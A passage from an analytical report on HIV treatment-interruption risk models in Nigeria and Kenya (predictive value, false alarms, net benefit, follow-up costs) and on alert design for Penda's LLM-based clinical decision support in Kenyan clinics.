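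The Haitian and Kenyan models have the same gap despite their size. Wu and colleagues tested the Haitian model on a random quarter of patients from the same 167 facilities that supplied the training data. Nearly half of all patients came from one region, Ouest, which matters because the model relies partly on location. Wu and colleagues want the model tested on later periods and on facilities left out of training before anyone deploys it widely. Developers can do such tests with existing data by training on records up to a certain date and testing on the following year, or by training on all regions but one and testing on the region left out, repeating this for each region.

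The Nigerian model of Ogbechie and colleagues shows why this matters. It predicts whether people who have just started treatment will come back for their first refill. Among the test patients, sensitivity was 81%, specificity 88% and positive predictive value 83%. The last figure is impressive, but it came from 16 years of records in which 41.4% of patients interrupted treatment. For a programme where only 3% do, the formula gives:

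positive predictive value = (0.81 × 0.03) / (0.81 × 0.03 + 0.12 × 0.97) = 0.0243 / 0.1407 ≈ 17%

The same calculation follows for 1,000 patients at three base rates. The middle rate, 14.2%, comes from the most recent patients in the Nigerian training data.

| Base rate | Interrupters flagged | Others flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.4% | 335 of 414 | 70 of 586 | 83% |
| 14.2% | 115 of 142 | 103 of 858 | 53% |
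| 3% | 24 of 30 | 116 of 970 | 17% |

The model is the same in every row. The share of correct flags falls because fewer patients interrupt treatment and more can be flagged by mistake. This share can vary widely even within one country. Ijaiya and colleagues found that 17.1% of patients interrupted treatment in Adamawa and 42.4% in Niger State. If their model's sensitivity and specificity were the same in both states, about 45% of flagged patients in Adamawa would interrupt treatment, compared with 74% in Niger State.

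A weakness of this calculation is that it assumes sensitivity and specificity stay the same, when they change too. Ogbechie and colleagues also tested their model on 1,107 people who started treatment between March and October 2021, after the training data ended. Sensitivity was similar to before, at 79%, but specificity had risen to 94%. The positive predictive value was 77%, which implies a base rate of about 20%. With the old specificity, the positive predictive value would have been nearer 62%. The formula therefore gives a useful first estimate for a new site, but local data should replace that estimate as soon as they are available.

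The model had done well on later patients, but it still wasn't ready for the clinic. In a 15-week field test in 2022, the software scored 25 new patients and flagged none of them, because their predicted risks ran from 1.8% to 25.7% and the threshold was 50%. A test with so few patients and no flags can't show whether the model works. The developers had also built the model for patients who received 30 days of drugs, and by the time of the test most new patients were getting 90 days.

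The Nigerian paper also reports that interruptions fell from 58.6% among people who started treatment before 2017 to 14.2% among those who started between October 2019 and February 2021. This fall came before the model's field test, which began in April 2022, so the model can't explain it. Even a fall after the launch would be weak evidence by itself, because clinics might have begun giving out longer drug supplies or tracing more patients in the same months. Record-keeping can change as well. Ogbechie and colleagues say that staff entered data more promptly and completely once the model was in the EMR. If more drug pick-ups reach the database, recorded interruptions fall even if every patient behaves as before. Separating these causes requires a comparison with similar clinics without the tool over the same period.

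### Results for each group of patients

A model's average performance can hide a group for whom it works badly. Ijaiya and colleagues found that sensitivity was 69.2% for both women and men but varied by age. The model flagged 71.0% of treatment interruptions among people aged 40 and over, but only 52.9% among children under 10 and 54.0% among those aged 10 to 14. A clinic that relied on the flags alone would miss nearly half of the children who were about to interrupt treatment.

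Such figures are less reliable when they come from few patients. The whole Nigerian dataset had only 499 people aged 10 to 14. If the final test set held 16% of them, matching its share of the full dataset, the 54.0% comes from about 80 children. A result from so few children is weak evidence that the model does worse at 12 than at 16, though it is a good reason to collect more data on that age group.

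In HIV care, the groups worth checking, besides those defined by age and sex, include pregnant women, patients in their first months of treatment and patients with many blank fields in their records. When general models work poorly for a group, some developers build a separate tool for it. *Development and validation of a prediction tool to support engagement in HIV care* describes one for Kenyans aged 10 to 24, with a version that uses only EMR data and another that adds survey questions. A separate tool has fewer patients to draw on, though, and the survey sample may have been too small to assess predictors, such as drug use, that fewer than 10% of the young people had.

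### Cheaper ways to choose patients

Developers usually compare their model with other models. A clinic manager would rather know whether it beats what the staff could do without one.

A score that predicts treatment interruption should be compared with the most obvious alternative, a prediction based on appointment history alone. Esra and colleagues sorted visits into ten categories, one for repeat interrupters and the rest based on whether the patient was on time, late or more than 28 days late at that visit and the one before. After an on-time visit, 6.3% of patients interrupted treatment at the next one, compared with 23.5% after two interruptions in a row. A model that used only these categories identified 48.1% of interruptions, while the full model, which added age, sex, viral load and other data, identified 62.4%.

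But the full model also flagged more visits, about 363 per 1,000 compared with about 297 for the categories alone, based on its published sensitivity and specificity. Staff who picked the same numbers of visits at random would catch 36% and 30% of interruptions, respectively. The full model beat random picking by about 26 percentage points and the categories beat it by 18, so roughly 70% of the full model's gain over random picking came from attendance history.

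A clerk could apply an even cruder rule without a computer, marking everyone who was more than 14 days late today or more than 28 days late last time. According to the counts in the same paper, this would mark about 25% of visits and catch about 38% of the coming interruptions. About 12% of the marked patients would interrupt treatment, compared with just under 8% overall. The rule is weak, but it's free, and every nurse can see why a patient is on the list.

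Adding more data or using a more complex method often improves predictions only slightly. In Kenya, Cox regression, a standard statistical method from the 1970s, had a concordance of 0.79 for first interruptions, compared with 0.81 for the best machine-learning model. When Maskew and colleagues refitted their model on the trial data, adding patients' answers to questions about topics such as employment, travel time and whether they had told anyone about their HIV status raised the AUC from 0.603 to 0.614. That gain seems too small to justify having a nurse ask the questions in a ten-minute visit, and it could easily be chance, because the test set contained only 200 missed visits.

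Attendance history has a serious gap because new patients don't have any. About a quarter of the people Esra and colleagues counted as lost never returned after their first visit. A model using data available on the first day could add the most for new patients, the group Ogbechie and colleagues chose.

A risk score should also be compared with the judgement of people who know the patients. In *Limited Predictability of Client Attendance in a Support Program for HIV Vertical Transmission Prevention*, Olckers, Lam and colleagues (2025) compared machine learning with community health workers' predictions in a programme that helps mothers avoid passing HIV to their children. Their main conclusion, as the title indicates, was that attendance was hard to predict. The charity involved, mothers2mothers, trains and employs local women living with HIV as its community health workers, according to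 Mvubu, Makhupula and colleagues in *Predicting Early Exit From a Health Program*. A client's attendance next month may depend on a new job, a quarrel at home or the price of a taxi, which nobody enters in a record in advance.

Comparing the model's predictions with health workers' own costs a programme almost nothing. Before any scores appear, each health worker names the 20 of her 200 clients she thinks are most likely to miss a visit. The model lists its own top 20, and the programme later counts the missed visits on both lists. If the health worker and the model correctly pick different clients, combining their lists may be better than choosing one.

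### A silent run on live records

Retrospective tests use cleaned records, so a risk score should also be tested in shadow mode, in which the software scores real patients as they come in and stores the results where staff can't see them. Each stored result should include the date, the model version and the exact inputs, because clerks may correct the record later.

A shadow run can reveal practical faults that an AUC doesn't measure. Scores may arrive after the patient has gone home, a third of patients may lack the data for a score, or a clinic may get 60 flags a week when it has time to call ten people. In the Nigerian field test, the team found within weeks that almost nobody still fitted the group the model was for. A shadow run could have shown this before the team trained staff at ten sites to interpret the scores.

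Accuracy takes longer to measure. A patient who collects 90 days of drugs today can't be counted as having interrupted treatment until day 118. If the programme then allows two months for late data entry, as Maskew and colleagues did, the first results arrive about six months after the first scores. The wait is worthwhile because this is the last chance to measure accuracy before staff act on the scores. Once they start phoning flagged patients, some who would have stopped treatment will stay, and those patients will look like false alarms in the data.

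A silent run can't show whether nurses would act on a flag, or whether acting on it would keep patients in treatment, because staff don't see the scores.

### Standards, and a version for small programmes

Two international standards cover most of these tests. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, lists 27 items that a paper about a prediction model should report. They include where and when the data were collected, the definition of the outcome, the choice of sample size, the handling of missing values, the model's performance overall and in key groups, and whether others can get the code and data. A paper can satisfy TRIPOD+AI by accurately describing a bad model, so PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge the model itself. It has 16 questions about how developers built the model and 18 about how they evaluated it, in four areas: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and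 analysis.

Kwarah and colleagues used the original PROBAST, which has 20 questions, and rated nine of the 12 models (75%) at high risk of bias, two at low risk and one unclear. A single "no" or "probably no" puts the whole model in the high-risk group. Some of the bad marks reflect poor reporting; for ten of the models, the amount of missing data was not reported. Readers therefore can't rely on the published accuracy of most of these models, though the ratings don't show that the published figures are wrong.

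A district programme with one data officer won't complete either checklist, and shouldn't have to, because most items are the developer's job. It can ask the developer for a completed TRIPOD+AI checklist and a test on later patients, and turn the model down if neither exists. The local test can then be fairly small, with at least 100 patients who had the outcome, by a common rule of thumb. With 100 interruptions and a measured sensitivity of 80%, the true sensitivity is probably between 72% and 88%, which is close enough for a decision. Reaching 100 interruptions takes about 1,000 scored patients at a base rate of 10% and about 3,300 at 3%, so small clinics would have to pool their data.

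With those records in a spreadsheet, the officer can count how many interruptions the model correctly predicted, compare predicted and actual rates in a few risk groups, and repeat the count for children and for new patients. The officer can also rank patients by how late they were for recent visits. If the model identifies no more interruptions than this ranking for the same number of phone calls, the programme can use the ranking instead and spend the server money on airtime.

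## How many risk flags are false alarms, and when are they worth acting on?

Kenya's Ministry of Health has published three months of results from the treatment-interruption flags in KenyaEMR. They cover more than a million appointments, enough to count the false alarms and estimate the cost of follow-up.

### What clinics see and what they should do

The model uses programme records (medical history and demographic details) and survey data. The 2023 guide from KenyaHMIS describes a score on the patient's page and a chart of how that score has changed over time. Staff can also download the list of high-risk patients as a spreadsheet. Scoring takes a lot of computing power and sometimes slowed the whole record system, so by March 2026 KenyaHMIS had released a version that runs separately.

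Each risk level has its own package of care, which Nyagah sets out as follows:

| Risk level | What staff should do |
|---|---|
| High | Discuss which appointments suit the patient; offer early pick-up, or pick-up by a treatment supporter or at a nearby facility; send reminders; assign a case manager; give at least three sessions of treatment education; offer drug delivery in the community |
| Medium | Send reminders; assign a case manager; give at least one education session; offer flexible ways to collect drugs |
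| Low | Usual care |

### Twelve flags for each interruption

The results for July to September 2024 are:

| Risk level | Appointments | Interruptions | Interruption rate | Share of all interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 280,196 | 22,511 | 8.03% | 64% |
| Medium | 280,196 | 7,246 | 2.59% | 20% |
| Low | 560,392 | 5,617 | 1.00% | 16% |
| All | 1,120,784 | 35,374 | 3.16% | 100% |

If only "high risk" counts as a flag, the positive predictive value is 8% and the sensitivity is 64%. Staff get about 12 flags for each interruption correctly predicted, and 257,685 of the flags are false alarms. Patients in the low-risk half get no extra help, yet they have 5,617 interruptions.

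The model does better than chance. Flagging a quarter of the appointments caught 64% of the interruptions, while picking a quarter at random would catch 25%. But the "medium" label is misleading, because those patients interrupted treatment less often than the average patient.

A better model would barely reduce the number of false alarms if it still flagged 280,196 appointments. Only 35,374 interruptions happened, so even a perfect model would raise 244,822 false alarms. About 95% of the actual false alarms therefore come from flagging a quarter of all appointments when only 3% end in an interruption. Avoiding them requires flagging fewer appointments, which means missing more interruptions.

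The three risk levels hold exactly 25%, 25% and 50% of the appointments, to the nearest appointment. Cut-offs fixed in advance would be unlikely to produce that split, so the ministry probably ranked the quarter's appointments afterwards, and the flags that staff saw at the time may have been split differently. Some apparent false alarms may also be patients whom follow-up kept in treatment. If every flagged patient had received follow-up that prevented one interruption in five, about 28,100 of them would have interrupted treatment without it, and their underlying risk would have been 10% instead of 8%.

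Counting appointments also gives different results from counting patients, because a patient with monthly appointments can appear three times in one quarter, while one with six months of tablets may not appear at all. Momanyi (2024), in *Differentiation of Re-engagement to Care in Kenya, Next Steps*, gives an interruption rate of 1.3% for the same three months, or some 17,300 of about 1.34 million people in treatment. This is half the number of interruptions in the ministry's appointment data. Part of the gap may come from people who were more than 28 days late but returned before the quarter ended, because a count of patients at the end of the quarter would leave them out. A programme that takes its base rate from one source and its flags from the other will badly misjudge how many of its flags are false alarms.

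### What the follow-up costs

The package doesn't specify how long an education session lasts. If each session takes 15 minutes, three sessions take 45 minutes per flag. The quarter's high-risk appointments would then require about 210,000 hours, the working time of about 440 full-time staff. This is an upper estimate for the minimum package, because a patient flagged at three appointments doesn't need nine sessions. If patients were flagged at two appointments each on average, the total would be about 105,000 hours.

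The burden looks more manageable at a single clinic. *Kenya PEPFAR 2025 Data Release*, a fact sheet from the American AIDS research foundation amfAR, covers about 3,100 Kenyan facilities that provide HIV treatment. If the 210,000 hours were spread evenly, each facility would spend about five hours a week. A clinic with a counsellor could probably find that time, but it would come out of HIV testing, tracing patients who have missed a visit, or counselling patients whose treatment is failing. A clinic where a clinical officer does everything would give up about four short consultations for every flag. With 12 flags per interruption, staff would spend roughly nine hours on education for each patient who was really going to interrupt treatment, and some of those patients would still interrupt it.

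Even phone calls can exceed a programme's capacity. aidsmap's *Machine learning* (2026) reports on a pilot in western Kenya that Joseph Hogan of Brown University presented at an HIV conference. The model flagged 12,696 people, 27% of clients, for a call before their next visit. The outreach team called only 54% of them because it lacked staff and airtime. It reached 64% of those it called, or about a third of everyone flagged.

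### Weighing true flags against false ones

Whether 12 flags per interruption is too many depends on how much a missed interruption matters compared with an unnecessary follow-up. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains a standard way to put the two on one scale. The programme chooses *p*, the lowest risk at which it would want staff to act. If it would follow up at most 20 patients to reach one who was going to interrupt treatment, *p* is 1 in 20, or 5%. If it would follow up at most 10, *p* is 10%.

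The choice of *p* sets a price for a false alarm. At 5%, the manager accepts 19 false alarms for one true case, so each false alarm costs 1/19 of a true case. In general the price is *p* / (1 − *p*), and the formula is:

net benefit = true positives / *N* − (false positives / *N*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

where *N* is the number of patients or, with the Kenyan figures, of appointments. At a *p* of 5%, the 257,685 false alarms cost as much as 13,562 true cases are worth. The flags found 22,511, so the programme comes out ahead by 8,949, or 8.0 per 1,000 appointments. That is as good as finding 8 interruptions per 1,000 appointments with no false alarms at all. At 10%, each false alarm costs 1/9 of a true case, and together they cost 28,632. The programme is now behind by 6,121, or 5.5 per 1,000, and would do better to ignore the flags.

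The break-even point is 8%, the same as the positive predictive value. The list has about 12 names per interruption, so it is worth using for someone willing to go through 20 names to find one, but not for someone who would stop at 10.

The same calculation can compare wider and narrower flags. The figures below are net benefit per 1,000 appointments:

| Lowest risk worth acting on (*p*) | Follow up high risk only | Follow up high and medium risk | Follow up everyone |
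|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.4 | 16.9 | 11.8 |
| 5% | 8.0 | 1.6 | −19.4 |
| 10% | −5.5 | −26.1 | −76.0 |

At a 5% threshold, following up both groups still shows a small gain, but only because the gain from high-risk patients outweighs the loss from medium-risk ones. A programme should therefore test each added group separately. Here the medium group, with a rate of 2.59%, is worth a cheap text message but probably not a counselling session. Different parts of the package can have different thresholds, and the ministry's three levels already partly allow for this.

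### Follow-up that doesn't work

Every true case the model finds raises net benefit, whether or not anyone can help that patient. How well the follow-up works affects net benefit only through the threshold, *p*. Vickers and colleagues point out that a more effective treatment justifies a lower threshold, because it does more good for patients at the same risk.

Suppose a programme is willing to deliver up to 100 packages of care to prevent one interruption. If the package prevents one in five of the interruptions that would otherwise happen, it is worth giving to patients whose risk is at least 5%, since 5% × 1/5 is 1 in 100. If it prevents only one in ten, the threshold doubles to 10%, and if it prevents none, no level of risk is high enough. Patients flagged in Kenya have a risk of 8%, so preventing one interruption takes 62 deliveries of the more effective package or 124 of the less effective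 one. The same flags from the same model are therefore worth acting on only with the more effective package.

The western Kenyan pilot provides only limited evidence of how well the Kenyan package works. Among flagged patients, about 38% of those the team called came back on time, whether or not it reached them, compared with 32% of those it never called. That is a difference of six percentage points, or one extra on-time visit for every 17 people called. The figure was 43% among patients the team reached, but people who answer the phone are probably easier to keep in care anyway. Neither comparison was randomised, and coming on time is a stricter test than avoiding a 28-day gap.

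The education sessions in particular may not help much. Momanyi reports a 2023 survey of 822 Kenyans who had interrupted treatment and come back. The most common reasons were travel (25.5%), money (20.0%) and work (11.8%), while only 2.2% had forgotten the appointment. Three talks about why treatment matters don't address these problems. Early pick-up before a journey, or collection at a clinic near a patient's work, fits these reasons better and takes far less staff time. The survey couldn't include people who never returned, whose reasons may differ, so education could still help some of them.

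### Setting the threshold by risk or by staff time

A programme can flag everyone above a chosen risk, or as many people as its staff can see. Kenya's published risk levels resemble the second method because they are fixed shares of appointments. So does the "red" group used by Maskew and colleagues in South Africa, which is the riskiest 10% of visits.

Flagging a fixed share of appointments keeps the workload steady, and it works even if the percentages are badly calibrated, because only the ranking matters. But the chance that a flag is correct changes with the base rate. The ministry's overall interruption rate was 2.2% in July 2024 and 6.1% in January 2025. If the top quarter of appointments had contained 64% of interruptions in both months, the positive predictive value would have been under 6% in July and nearly 16% in January. A manager with a *p* of 10% should have ignored the July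 list and worked through the January one, even though both lists would have been the same length.

With a fixed risk threshold, a flag always means the same minimum risk, but this requires well-calibrated scores, which few of these models have. The list of flagged clients also grows in a crisis, when staff are likely to be short. A fixed threshold also distributes work unevenly between areas. In Nyagah's figures for Turkana County, the share of clients at high risk ranges from 11% in two sub-counties to 21% in another.

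The sensible arrangement is for staff to start with the patient at highest risk and stop when they run out of time or when the risk falls below *p*, whichever comes first. The order matters a great deal when time is short. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, propose calculating the net benefit that a programme can achieve with the resources it has. In the Kenyan case, if staff could follow up only 54% of the flags and picked them at random, the net benefit at a *p* of 5% would fall from 8.0 to 4.3 per 1,000 appointments. Picking the highest scores first would avoid part of that loss without any extra follow-ups. If clinics regularly run out of time before reaching patients whose risk is well above *p*, they need more staff, and lowering the threshold will only make their lists longer.

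A single threshold also doesn't account for some interruptions being more harmful than others. A pregnant woman who stops treatment may pass HIV to her child, and someone with advanced disease may die. A lower *p* is reasonable for these patients. Momanyi's proposed priorities for tracing people a week after a missed appointment reflect this difference in harm, and include pregnant and breastfeeding women, people under 20, people with advanced disease or abnormal laboratory results, and those in their first six months of treatment. Such a list can't replace a risk score, however. People with more than six months on treatment accounted for 85% of interruptions in July to September 2024, because there are so many of them.

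### Did the flags bring interruptions down?

Nyagah also reports that the monthly interruption rate rose from 2.2% in July 2024 to 3.7% in September and 6.1% in January 2025, then fell every month to 4.2% in June. She suggests that targeting high-risk patients may have contributed to the fall.

The timing gives little support to the idea that the flags caused the fall. KenyaHMIS published its instructions for using them in July 2023, so they were already available while the rate nearly tripled. They could still explain the fall if clinics began acting on them much more often in early 2025, but cuts to US aid would have made that harder. On 24 January, the US government issued a stop-work order for foreign aid. *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze* (Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2026) traces its effects across the countries that PEPFAR supports. In *Impacts of U.S. pause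 of foreign assistance on global AIDS programmes* (2025), UNAIDS's Kenya office reports that PEPFAR-supported health workers stopped work and some county governments recalled staff from leave. According to amfAR, PEPFAR spending in Kenya fell by 21% between 2024 and 2025, and 7,722 staff were lost. KenyaEMR also had maintenance gaps, according to a March ministry report quoted in The Star's *Why Duale wants health data moved to local servers* (2025).

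The freeze can't explain most of the earlier rise, because the rate had already reached 5.6% in December. Something else must have changed in 2024. *Kenya Vertical Transmission Prevention Updates* (Awuor, Nyagah and colleagues, 2025) attributes a decline in HIV testing of pregnant women that year to a new national health insurance fund and revised reporting tools. Both could also have affected treatment visits or the way staff recorded them. Suspiciously, the patient-based rate hardly moved, from 1.2% to 1.3%, in the quarter when the monthly appointment rate climbed from 2.2% to 3.7%.

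Data problems could also have produced part of the fall. Late data entry inflates the recorded rate until clerks catch up. Awuor and colleagues report that EMR functions and data staffing were partly disrupted in February 2025, were improving by May and had fully recovered by September. This recovery fits the fall in the rate. The explanation is weaker if the ministry calculated all the monthly rates later in the year, after the late entries had arrived.

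The number of treated patients in PEPFAR's Kenyan reports fell by 5.9% between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, mostly because some clinics stopped reporting. If those clinics also stopped sending data to the ministry, and if they had the worst interruption rates, the national average would improve with no change in anyone's care. But they would need an interruption rate of about 37% to produce the whole fall in the national rate, from 6.1% to 4.2%. That isn't believable, so lost reports can account for only part of it.

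Some of the improvement is probably real, because the clinics that reported throughout had almost as many people on treatment in July to September 2025 as a year earlier, despite the cuts. But the flags would be only one of the causes. Palladium Kenya's *Enhancing HIV Treatment Continuity* (2023) describes the project behind them, HIFADHI, which also includes text-message reminders, a patient app and an electronic directory for transfers between clinics. The directory alone could lower the recorded interruption rate by revealing silent transfers. The project aims for a rate below 1%. Its presenters reported 2.9% in October 2023, and the rate was higher in June 2025.

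The ministry could test its suggestion with records it already holds. If targeting worked, interruptions should have fallen proportionally more among high-risk patients than among low-risk ones, and most of all at clinics that delivered the full package. A randomised comparison would give stronger evidence. Researchers in Eldoret planned to enrol 80,000 patients and compare clinics that act on the risk lists with clinics that don't, according to *Data Science for Decision Support in the HIV Care Cascade*, Tundra Space's copy of the trial's registry entry. They planned to finish at the end of October 2026.

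## How can alerts be designed so that clinicians keep reading them?

Staff can work through a list of risk flags when the clinic is quiet, but an alert during a visit takes the clinician's attention away from the patient, and visits often last only about ten minutes. Clinicians who keep getting irrelevant alerts may start to close them unread, including the few that matter. Researchers call this alert fatigue and often blame it when decision support fails to change care, but they rarely measure it.

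### What an override rate can't show

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for clinicians. Twelve reported the number of alerts, ten reported the override rate (the share that clinicians dismissed or didn't act on), and ten reported the acceptance rate (the share they acted on). Only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Only one gave a measure of fatigue, and it used the number of alerts, which can't show whether clinicians have stopped reading them.

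An override rate is easy to calculate from the EMR's logs, but it doesn't show whether the alerts or the clinicians are at fault. In a hypothetical example, clinicians at each of two clinics override 80 of 100 alerts. A response is appropriate if the clinician accepts a correct alert or overrides a wrong one.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong alerts | 80 | 10 |
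| Alerts overridden | 80 | 80 |
| Correct alerts overridden | 0 | 75 |
| Wrong alerts accepted | 0 | 5 |
| Appropriate responses | 100 | 20 |

Clinicians at Clinic A and Clinic B both dismiss 80% of alerts, but Clinic A's clinicians are careful and their alerts are bad, while Clinic B's clinicians are dismissing mostly good alerts. A manager who saw only the dismissal rate might send Clinic A's staff on a training course, or switch off alerts that Clinic B's patients need.

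Even Clinic B's figures don't prove alert fatigue. Its clinicians may not have the recommended drug, or they may have disagreed with the alerts from the start. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Clinicians tired of alerts would probably dismiss every kind at a similar rate, so those in the study may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions. If so, explaining that danger more clearly might help more than showing fewer alerts.

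The review proposes defining alert fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes such as a busy season. Nobody has validated this definition, and applying it requires someone with clinical training to judge each response. If a physician reviewed 50 alerts a month, a fall from 70% to 50% appropriate responses would be about the smallest change between two months that she could distinguish from chance.

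In the randomised trial of AI Consult, clinicians followed the advice in red alerts far more often than they responded appropriately. They followed it at least partly in 77% of the 1,000 visits with red alerts that the expert panel reviewed, but according to Agweyu and colleagues, the panel considered the clinician's decision justified in only 284 of them. At least 289 of the 573 partial responses must therefore have fallen short in the panel's view. This is a poor result, but a single measurement can't establish alert fatigue because it doesn't show whether clinicians had responded better earlier.

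### Version 1: advice on request

Penda's hand-written rules covered only some conditions, so in February 2024 it added a button to the EMR that sent the current record to an LLM. The clinician chose the kind of feedback, waited for an answer and decided what to do with it. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases from the early rollout and rated the LLM's answers from 1 (harmful) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 answers a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and one case had too little documentation to judge.

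Good advice was of little use when clinicians did not request it. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used version 1 in about 60% of visits. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found from system logs that clinicians used the tool in only 21.7% of 258,106 visits between February and the start of October 2024, though the monthly share rose from 4% to 47%. The 60% may come from later months, or it may count uses instead of visits. Clinicians used the tool 20,085 times in September, sometimes more than once per visit, and dividing that by the monthly average of about 32,000 visits would give 62%.

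Obong'o and colleagues also gathered the views of 42 Penda staff, 26 of them clinical officers, through interviews, workflow observation and group discussion. Some clinicians used the tool for many tasks, while others saved it for complex cases or wanted it only to confirm a decision. If a case looked familiar, a clinician might not press the button for advice. A basic weakness of advice on request is that clinicians don't ask for help with mistakes they don't suspect.

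Clinicians also complained that the first answers, which ran to several paragraphs and included a teaching point, were too long for a busy clinic. Penda added a version of no more than one paragraph, which soon accounted for 61% of all uses. The long version accounted for 15%, although some clinicians still preferred it for learning or for hard cases.

Twenty interviewees said the tool complemented their own judgement, and 13 said it saved them the time of seeking a colleague's opinion. Nine thought it might lengthen visits. One compared using it to adding one and one on a calculator, which takes slightly longer than doing it in your head. Seven recalled being sceptical or afraid at first, including of being replaced by the tool, and said that training and support from colleagues had helped.

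Most of the complaints were that the tool fit local conditions poorly. It recommended drugs that Kenya doesn't have and tests that primary care clinics rarely do, and some of its advice on fluids for dehydration differed from the national protocol. Four interviewees said it misidentified medicines, and one of them said it classed a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. Slow or missing internet connections were another common complaint, even though Penda has better infrastructure than most Kenyan clinics.

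Ratings from the tool's own feedback buttons would have shown little of this. Clinicians rated 31% of version 1's answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were thumbs up. People who choose to ask for advice may be inclined to like it, and those who give up on the tool leave no ratings.

### Version 2: a check in the background

Version 2, which Penda introduced in January 2025, runs without the clinician asking for it. The EMR sends the record to the model whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five key fields and moves on. A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell means it found moderate concerns, and the clinician can open or ignore the alert. Red means a safety-critical problem. The clinician has to acknowledge the red pop-up but can then leave her decision unchanged.

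Timing was the hardest part of the design. Penda first tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then she had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was embarrassing. Running the check after each field gets the advice to her earlier, but her notes may still be unfinished, which caused a worse problem during testing. While a clinician was typing her notes, a red alert could appear about an earlier field. When she clicked to acknowledge it, the EMR treated the click as a sign that the notes were finished and sent the half-written text to the model. The model returned another red alert about the gaps, which she also had to acknowledge. Engineers broke the loop by changing the EMR so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered the check.

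The threshold for a red alert depends largely on the wording of the prompt and its examples. At first, gaps in the patient's history triggered too many red alerts. The missing questions were often reasonable, but asking and recording all of them would have changed how Penda's clinicians work. Penda loosened the threshold for history but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, because clinicians need vital signs to choose tests and make a diagnosis.

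The first design had only red pop-ups, so clinicians never saw moderately important advice. Penda added the yellow bell for that advice, and the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen would wait in case an alert was still coming.

Other faults appeared only after half of the clinicians had started using version 2 with patients. Surveys and online discussions showed that alerts included requests for tests the clinics lacked and for history that Penda doesn't routinely collect, so Penda changed the prompt again. Staff also watched clinicians at every clinic and found that answers were arriving too late because many simultaneous requests slowed the system. Engineers fixed this by rewriting the code. Penda had also considered speed when choosing the model, judging that a slower reasoning model, even if better on hard questions, would too often answer after the clinician had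 decided.

Some clinicians were still dissatisfied after these repairs. One reported that giving a single immediate dose produced a red alert for incomplete treatment, and others wanted fewer prompts. Visits also took a median of 16.4 minutes for clinicians with the tool and 13.0 for those without it, although the median was 11 minutes in both groups of the later randomised trial. Clinicians with the tool gave a thumbs down to about 13% of the answers they rated in the first two weeks, and to between 4% and 7% in later weeks. The prompt changes may explain this improvement, but clinicians rated only one answer in eight.

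### Visits "left in red"

Penda also ran version 2 on the visits of clinicians who didn't have access to it, without showing them its alerts. Penda could then compare clinicians with and without access on how often their visits triggered red alerts and how often they resolved them.

Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of any category was still red. A visit stays in red if the clinician acknowledges the alert but changes nothing, while correcting the problem will probably turn the next check yellow or green.

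In the first weeks the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts seemed to make almost no difference. Penda's reviewers found most of the red alerts sound, but some of the alerts had not been reliably visible. In one case from that period, in which an infant died, Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen red alerts recommending oxygen. An EMR should therefore log when each alert appears and when the clinician acknowledges it, so that reviewers can distinguish a display fault from a clinician's decision not to follow the alert.

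Penda then fixed the faults and began encouraging clinicians to act on the alerts. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached them weekly, and managers publicly recognised good use. Each clinician was also told her own left-in-red rate and which tenth of her peers she ranked in. The rate fell to about 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts but stayed at about 40% in the shadow group. The same prompt was used to review both groups, so a more lenient prompt can't explain the difference. The share of visits that began with a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid some problems before an alert appeared.

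The rank could also push clinicians to obey wrong alerts. Korom and colleagues had physicians rate a sample of visits from both groups without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives the share of visits in which they found a clinically meaningful error, by the colour of the last check:

| | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Investigations | 29% | 33% | 31% |
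| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

Errors in history, diagnosis and treatment were more common when the last check was red, but the physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red. For investigations, errors were not visibly related to the colour, so a clinician who ordered another test to clear a red alert might have improved her rank without improving the patient's care. The ratings are a rough standard, because two physicians reviewing the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Clinicians may also have been right to leave some of these visits in red, in which case red alerts as a whole were more accurate than the table suggests.

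A clinician can also turn a visit green by rewording her note. For instance, she might record an examination she didn't do, and this would count as a success under the left-in-red rate. The rate for the best-performing tenth of clinicians fell from 20% to 0%. Suppose a clinician keeps it at 0% for 395 visits, the median number in the study, and 40% of those visits begin with a red alert. In the later trial, the panel judged about 4% of red alerts somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. At that rate, she would get six or seven such alerts, and would have to follow them, reword her notes to clear them, or hope that the next check gave a different result.

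There is no direct evidence that the ranking caused harm. Treatment errors fell by more after the campaign began than before it, which would be surprising if clinicians were mostly obeying bad advice, though the technical repairs probably helped too. The ranking was probably useful at first, when most unresolved alerts pointed to real problems. It becomes riskier as clinicians fix the obvious problems, because they have good reason to disagree with a larger share of the remaining red alerts. Penda could reduce this risk by letting clinicians record a reason for overriding an alert, having a physician review a sample of those reasons, and counting justified overrides in the clinician's favour. Investigations should stay out of the ranking until red alerts about them predict errors.

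### Simple reminders in HIV clinics

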